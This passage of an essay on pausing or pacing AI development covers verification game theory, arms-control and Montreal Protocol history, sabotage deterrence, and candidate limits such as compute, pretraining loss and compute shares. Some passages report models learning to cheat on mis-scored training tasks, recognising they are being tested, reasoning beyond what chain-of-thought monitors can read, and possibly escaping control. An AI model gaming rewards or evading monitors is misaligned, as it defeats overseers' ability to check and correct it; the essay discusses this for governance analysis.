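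In an assurance game, the countries also need some trust. With a 50% risk of catastrophe, A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to stop. If the risk is 60%, a 29% chance that B will stop is enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) recommends changing the payoffs so that cooperation requires less trust, and giving the parties more reason to trust each other.

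People may race even when they can see it will leave them worse off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each unsafe move earns more points than a safe one but adds to the player's risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Racing therefore leaves both worse off once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, but the unsafe move still earns more in any single round. As the title indicates, players made unsafe moves when they fell behind.

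### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that a country has agreed to stop and is considering covert continuation. Compared with keeping the agreement, it gains *G* if nobody detects the work and loses *L* if somebody does. *L* includes any penalties, the money it wasted and the benefits it loses when the agreement collapses. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating pays when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

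which is true unless *d* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.4. If the secret work would gain 60 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 60/75, or 0.8. To bring it back down to 0.4, the other parties would have to raise the loss from 15 to 90. The larger a technology's benefits, the better the detection or the heavier the penalties an agreement needs.

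Detection must also come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a game in which each government either pauses or secretly advances, and nobody can punish a country that has already broken out. If inspectors discover 90% of secret programmes but half of those discoveries come too late, the effective probability of detection is 45%, which is enough to deter a country that would gain 10 but not one that would gain 60.

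A country might also keep part of what it gained before it was caught. If it keeps a share *s*, the threshold becomes *G*/[(1 − *s*)*G* + *L*]. With *G* = 60 and *L* = 15, a country that keeps a quarter of the gain neither gains nor loses by cheating when detection is certain. If it keeps more than a quarter, no amount of inspection will deter it.

Faster research makes it harder to catch a secret programme before it finishes. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret programme, they have a 67% chance of finding one that takes five years, but only a 36% chance if AI reduces the work to two years. Better inspection can compensate, but *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that no country will pay more for verification than it gains from the agreement.

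### Why inspection can be dangerous

The simplest way to make cheating more likely to be detected is to let each side inspect the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes that the United States and China each be able to check compliance independently. But *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control, because the access that reveals cheating also reveals a country's weaknesses.

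Coe and Vaynman point out that arms races waste money. Two rivals could usually agree to keep the same balance of power at a lower cost, yet such agreements are rare. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a country could open its territory so completely that cheating would be obvious at once.

In one model of such agreements, inspections must be intrusive enough to make cheating unprofitable, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 0.8 probability of detection, but any inspections that raise it above 0.6 would expose the host to attack. Then no agreement is possible, even if both countries sincerely want one. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

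Iraq is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials assumed he was hiding weapons, and that assumption contributed to the invasion of 2003.

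Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check the limits without inspections. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them because they would have discovered how poorly supplied its forces were. That discovery might have convinced France that Britain could not keep its promise to defend it against Germany.

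Better inspection procedures can sometimes make it possible to check compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own secret facilities. American negotiators later devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

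The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of it. Politics also affected the results. The 1987 treaty became possible partly because Soviet leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that a change of leader or social unrest can create an opening for arms control, according to a summary by New Books Network. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that rivals can reach agreements when relations are tense.

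### Technologies with both civil and military uses

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others. If the military and civil forms of a technology look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. If the technology also has many uses, that access reveals more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapon technologies and found that agreements mostly failed in what they call the "dead zone", where both problems were present.

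| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civil forms look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits that spies could check |
| **Military and civil forms look alike** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no limits |

A technology can become easier to limit, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, armies kept their missiles in underground silos, while space agencies launched larger rockets from well-known sites. Each country could tell the two apart by satellite, and they agreed on limits without inspections.

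The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Inspections could have shown what each spacecraft was for, but American officials feared that inspectors would also learn too much about other military and commercial systems.

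Only five of the 24 technologies were in the dead zone, so the evidence for it is limited. One of the five, biotechnology, does have a treaty, although it has no effective means of verification.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone, because the same model can plan deliveries or military operations, and inspecting it could reveal commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems recognisable, for instance by running them on separate hardware.

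Their argument is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a general pause. A general pause would be easier to verify, because if nobody may train a model above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1920s, when governments could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that would have been absurdly expensive. A general pause on AI would also postpone the civilian benefits, and inspectors might still see valuable secrets.

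### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best-known agreement to give up a useful product. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-flammable chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

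Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon decided to go further. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010.

Manufacturers lacked good substitutes for CFCs in most uses when the negotiations began. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its research around 1980 because the alternatives would cost more and nobody had a reason to buy them. The prospect of regulation gave it a reason to resume. The agreement therefore helped create the substitutes that made it affordable. Some of them, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

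The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with them. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, or later sell to them, unless those countries could show that they were following the rules anyway. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. When few countries had joined, an outsider lost little trade, but once most had joined, each of the others did better by joining too.

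Poorer countries had used few CFCs and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and both countries then joined. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. Other countries responded mainly by paying to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

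Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States in the mid-1990s, after a tax had made legal supplies expensive. The most serious known violation came later and involved CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012, which implied that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year.

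The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level. Nobody has established where the rest of the increase came from, partly because large areas of the world lack suitable monitoring stations.

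Tracing the emissions took about six years, but the delay did little damage because the ozone layer changes slowly. Scientists in other countries could also detect the gas in the air, so nobody had to inspect a Chinese factory to discover the violation. An agreement on AI could not rely on harm being slow or on violations being detectable from abroad.

The temptation to cheat was also unusually small. The American government estimated that the original protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and benefit it by about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part. The United States therefore had good reason to stop even if its rivals didn't. A government would have similar reason to stop developing AI only if it believed that its own programme was likely to destroy it.

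### Rewards, reciprocal steps and penalties

Shared benefits can give countries a reason to keep to a pause, as the fund did for the protocol. If countries that pause receive new medicines or cheap access to existing AI models, those caught cheating lose these benefits, which raises *L*. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that such rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A single payment would leave nothing to withhold. Mueller also warns that sharing technology to reassure a rival can make the rival more dangerous, which is a reason to share new medicines before sharing the models that helped find them.

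Countries can also divide a long halt into short, reciprocal steps. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats gains 40 in the first round, then loses 20 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating for good. Cheating brings no net gain if each country gives the next round at least two-thirds as much weight as the present one. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later. Neither side required inspections, but both wanted to get rid of many of the weapons anyway. Reciprocity is much weaker if one round of cheating could give a country a permanent lead, because its rival might never get the chance to retaliate.

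Penalties deter a country tempted to cheat only if it expects other countries to impose them. It is less likely to expect this if the penalties would hurt those countries too. The protocol's trade restrictions were credible because members' producers benefited from shutting out foreign competitors. Cutting off trade with a major economy over a secret AI programme would be far more expensive, and governments might hesitate if the evidence was ambiguous.

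### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. In this view, no major power would let a rival gain total dominance through superintelligence. A threatened power would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly disrupt it, and if necessary attack its data centres with cyberweapons or missiles. A country that expected this would have less reason to seek such dominance.

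The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because they expect devastating retaliation. But MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it deters cheating more by reducing the expected gain than by adding a penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without the ability to detect and stop violations, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give countries a reason to develop ways to verify compliance.

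Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well continue. This makes *L* in the detection threshold close to zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless the rival is almost certain to find and destroy the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by doing so. The threat might then slow the race, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it would prevent one.

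Sabotage also requires good information about a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this information is harder to get than supporters of MAIM admit. A country that overestimated its rival's progress might attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, whether or not countries adopted MAIM. They may be right, but a policy that relies on attacks is still risky when the intelligence behind them is so uncertain.

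Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that an attack could escalate. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might risk American dominance rather than attack. They also doubt that an attack would achieve much, since a country can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates how vulnerable the work is, because frontier development needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, and rivals could block the supply of chips for months or years.

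Other researchers would rather make countries less afraid of losing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances and attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. These strategies partly conflict with MAIM, which works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable. Resilience would also do little to protect a country from a superintelligence that nobody could control.

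Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully automated AI research as the line that would justify sabotage. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, and point out that nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. But a power cut is easy to notice. Companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and a rival would have to judge from outside when human researchers had stopped making a difference.

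## What could a limit be set on?

Nobody can directly measure how close a developer is to building an AI system it cannot control, so a limit has to apply to a proxy, such as the computing power that goes into a model, how well the model predicts text, or how much of the developer's research AI carries out. A developer that wants to continue may find a way to keep the proxy within the limit while the danger grows, an example of Goodhart's law.

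### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to estimate from outside, because it depends mainly on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows the figure before training begins, so a limit can apply before the model exists.

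Several laws already use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate over limits. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers that cross these thresholds take on duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but don't have to stop training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting training above 10²⁴ operations.

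In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that some of these models set new records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run, even if it did not limit how fast it did research. Developers would still need compute for experiments and for generating training data, but a cap on each training run would not restrict that work.

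According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently, so the recommendation does not look self-serving.

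The disclosure covers "most" Claude models, so there may be exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN was worried about international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. The 20,000 chips in the example above would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the number of operations needed tenfold, 2,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time and would be much easier to hide. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more harmless work by universities and small companies under the limit.

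### Pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would take better algorithms into account, because it applies to the result of pretraining and not to the compute that went in. A language model gives every possible next token, or fragment of text, a probability. Its loss on that token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a passage has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.05, so the average loss is

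−ln(0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.75

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 2.1, as if the model had been choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens each time. People also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it on a set of its own source code (Cornelißen, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

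Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so developers can use falling loss as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Loss also sums up a model in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss, measured as log-perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI calculates loss per token with natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in this range gives the correct token a typical probability of about 50%, up from 37% for GPT-3.5.

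Pachocki's proposed "common limits" would each require developers to reach a milestone before crossing them. One such milestone is inventing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI staff soon clarified that they were not making a specific proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

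Developers may not have long to settle the details. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, instead of about a year and a half at the old rate, and 0.68 in about four months.

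The loss may not keep falling at the new rate. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

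Whatever the cause, scores on capability tests did not accelerate nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because some models make better use of the chance to write longer answers. Nobody can yet say how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount, so nobody can say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

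### Why loss can mislead

Kaplan objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report his supporting examples from both companies. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
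| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have done little to slow the company. Pachocki acknowledges the problem. It may now be more serious. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

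Each company measures loss on its own test data and uses its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so the table does not show that the Claude models are three times better at prediction than OpenAI's. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, giving each a total loss of 100. If one company's tokeniser splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, the average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a simple limit on loss per token first.

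This seems fairly easy to fix. Developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the test set secret, because otherwise a developer could train its model to do badly on it.

A developer subject to a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which a very capable model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, making its loss infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether it was a trick at all. For instance, a company could change its tokeniser or train the model to predict several tokens at once, and it might have good technical reasons for doing so. Kaplan adds that a worse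 loss costs a company almost nothing, since customers pay for the finished model. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

Loss can be misleading even if nobody manipulates it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can have a lower perplexity than another while being less accurate. Suppose two models must repeatedly choose between two tokens. One always gives the correct token a probability of 51%, so it is always right, but its loss is 0.67. The other gives the correct token a probability of 95% nine times out of ten and 5% the tenth time, so it is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is 0.35.

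Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably give smaller models much more intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and if there is a mistake in how one task is scored, the model may learn to pursue high scores by cheating. On Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Two models of intermediate size scored in between.

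That is weak evidence, because it comes from only four models and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out the reasoning that monitors read. Kaplan answers that the AI systems doing the monitoring will improve too. He may be right that a limit on pretraining alone would be worse than none, but Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements.

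Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be worth having despite these faults, if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would set a standard that developers could improve later. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted research on algorithms, because otherwise companies could save up their discoveries and use them all when the limit ended.

### Composite capability indices

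Kaplan would rather track what a model can do after all its training. A single benchmark is not enough, because models soon reach the highest possible score. Understanding AI describes this happening with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

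Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* of

1 / (1 + exp(*D* − *C*))

If a model's capability, *C*, equals a benchmark's difficulty, *D*, the model should score 50%. If *C* is two points higher than *D*, it should score 88%. Statisticians find the values of *C* and *D* that best fit all the known results. They can then add harder benchmarks as models improve, without testing every model on every benchmark.

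A capability index includes the gains from reinforcement learning and is fairly hard to manipulate. To make its model look less capable, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors could detect a lie more easily than a subtle change to pretraining. But a company could also lower the score by not testing its model very hard. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, the score also depends on how much they are allowed to write. A limit on the index would therefore have to specify the test conditions.

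The best models are also becoming harder to test on the abilities that matter most in AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Companies may have to write their own benchmarks and keep them private, which makes their scores hard to check. According to an online summary called *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

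An index can only be measured once a model exists, and by then the company could already be using it internally or someone could steal it. Nobody knows which score would be dangerous, either. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for the best Claude model on sale, but nobody can tell from either score whether the model could escape human control. A model could also be exceptionally good at one test without this being visible in an average over hundreds. Kaplan therefore proposes measuring separately whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, as well as how much it speeds up AI research.

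### Share of compute

All the limits described so far apply to individual models, so researchers could keep improving their methods while they waited. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes restricting the research itself. A company would limit the share of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable, and use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

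The company would first log every job on its chips, recording who started it and which model and data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would convert hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit so that it could add them up. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities.

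In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share it spends on capabilities from 66% to 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In a shorter account of the scheme, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (rapid recursive self-improvement) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

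An advantage of the scheme is that companies could keep earning money from their existing models and even serve more customers. But it caps only the share of computing power used for capabilities research, so the amount could still grow. A company that cut its share from 66% to 20% would be doing as much capabilities research as before once its total computing power had grown to 3.3 times its original level. If companies keep buying chips quickly, the cap would have to fall every year to maintain the same slowdown.

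The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, but admit that they cannot define the term precisely. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies could not evade by renaming their projects. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does, but it would remove the incentive to spend more on safety. They settle for a narrower one that treats doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a mistake in that direction wastes less of the slowdown. They are not concerned about work that needs little computing power. That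 is reasonable while progress depends on large experiments, but a researcher with a very good idea may be able to make progress without them.

A company could also break the rules by renting chips elsewhere or misclassifying jobs. Dean and Larsen treat both as serious loopholes and say their basic scheme is not secure enough to verify a slowdown without additional audits.

### Speed limits on automated AI research

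Many people who want to slow AI are most afraid of recursive self-improvement, so some propose limiting it directly. Amodei includes a speed limit on it among five principles for AI legislation. His proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants a delay because he sees no natural line between ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and a system that builds its own successor.

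A waiting period would give evaluators time to study each model before it influenced the next one. It would slow research by less than one might expect, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lifland models its effect on the arrival of two kinds of AI, one that could fully automate AI research and another that could do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
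|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a wide range, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period to every new model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks. In Lifland's model, those waits would still achieve more than Anthropic's decision to delay one pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland expects that delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

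It is easy to check the dates of a waiting period but hard to check whether anyone is using the model during it. An engineer might ask the new model for advice, or a team might use its answers to train another model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a waiting period needs the same audited records as a limit on compute, because without them a company could run the new model on chips that nobody was monitoring. A law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If it did so with an index, a company could release a series of small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger a waiting period.

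A limit could also be set on how much AI speeds up AI research. A company might agree, for example, to slow down if AI made its research more than three times as fast. Such a limit would track the danger very closely, but it would require knowing how fast the research would have gone without AI, which people already disagree about. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets METR's study of Anthropic as showing that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress.

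*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes, offers another explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that progress on Epoch's index became almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI was responsible for that acceleration, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. AI agents were not good enough to have caused the first, so perhaps the second was also due to reinforcement learning, which Anthropic scaled up later. If experts cannot agree whether AI has already doubled the speed of research, a company could easily dispute that it had crossed such a limit.

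### Bans on lines of research

Governments or companies could also prohibit particular kinds of research, as Berg's group did when it named the DNA experiments that biologists should postpone. One candidate for a ban is "neuralese", in which a model would reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Larsen and Dean mention that avoiding it would be a safeguard but would make AI development less efficient. A ban would preserve the written reasoning that monitors now rely on, and auditors could check for violations by examining how a model works.

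Broader bans would be harder to define. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting research on pretraining algorithms, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research that makes AI more capable or allows developers to train it with less compute. Such restrictions would address the main weakness of compute thresholds. But new algorithms can come from small experiments or from work with another purpose, and a researcher can remember an idea without leaving a record. AI researchers also do not know which discovery would make AI dangerous, whereas the biologists who want to prevent mirror life know exactly which organism they are worried about. A ban on AI research would therefore have to cover a large amount of useful work or risk missing the dangerous discovery.

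### How the candidates compare

The quantities that are easiest to measure are mostly the least directly related to the danger. This is a reason to use compute or loss as an early warning, and then to decide whether to continue based on capability tests and records of AI's role in research.

| Limit on | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High: outsiders can estimate it from chips and time | Medium: better algorithms get round it | Low: the same compute buys more capability each year |
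| Pretraining loss | High within a company, lower between companies | Low without expert auditors | Medium: it misses reinforcement learning |
| Composite capability index | Medium: only after training, under fixed test conditions | Medium: a weaker product loses sales, but a company can test it less hard | Medium: an average can hide a dangerous skill |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Medium: it needs complete logs and a workable definition | Low without strict audits | Fairly high: it restricts the research itself |
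| Waiting period before using a model for AI research | Medium: dates are clear, but use is hard to see | Medium: small improvements may not count | High: it slows self-improvement directly |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Low: nobody knows the speed without AI | Low: a company can dispute the cause | Very high |
| Particular lines of research | High for a specific method, low for a broad field | Low for broad bans: researchers can relabel the work | High only if the ban covers the right discovery |

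## How would anyone know that the time to stop had come?

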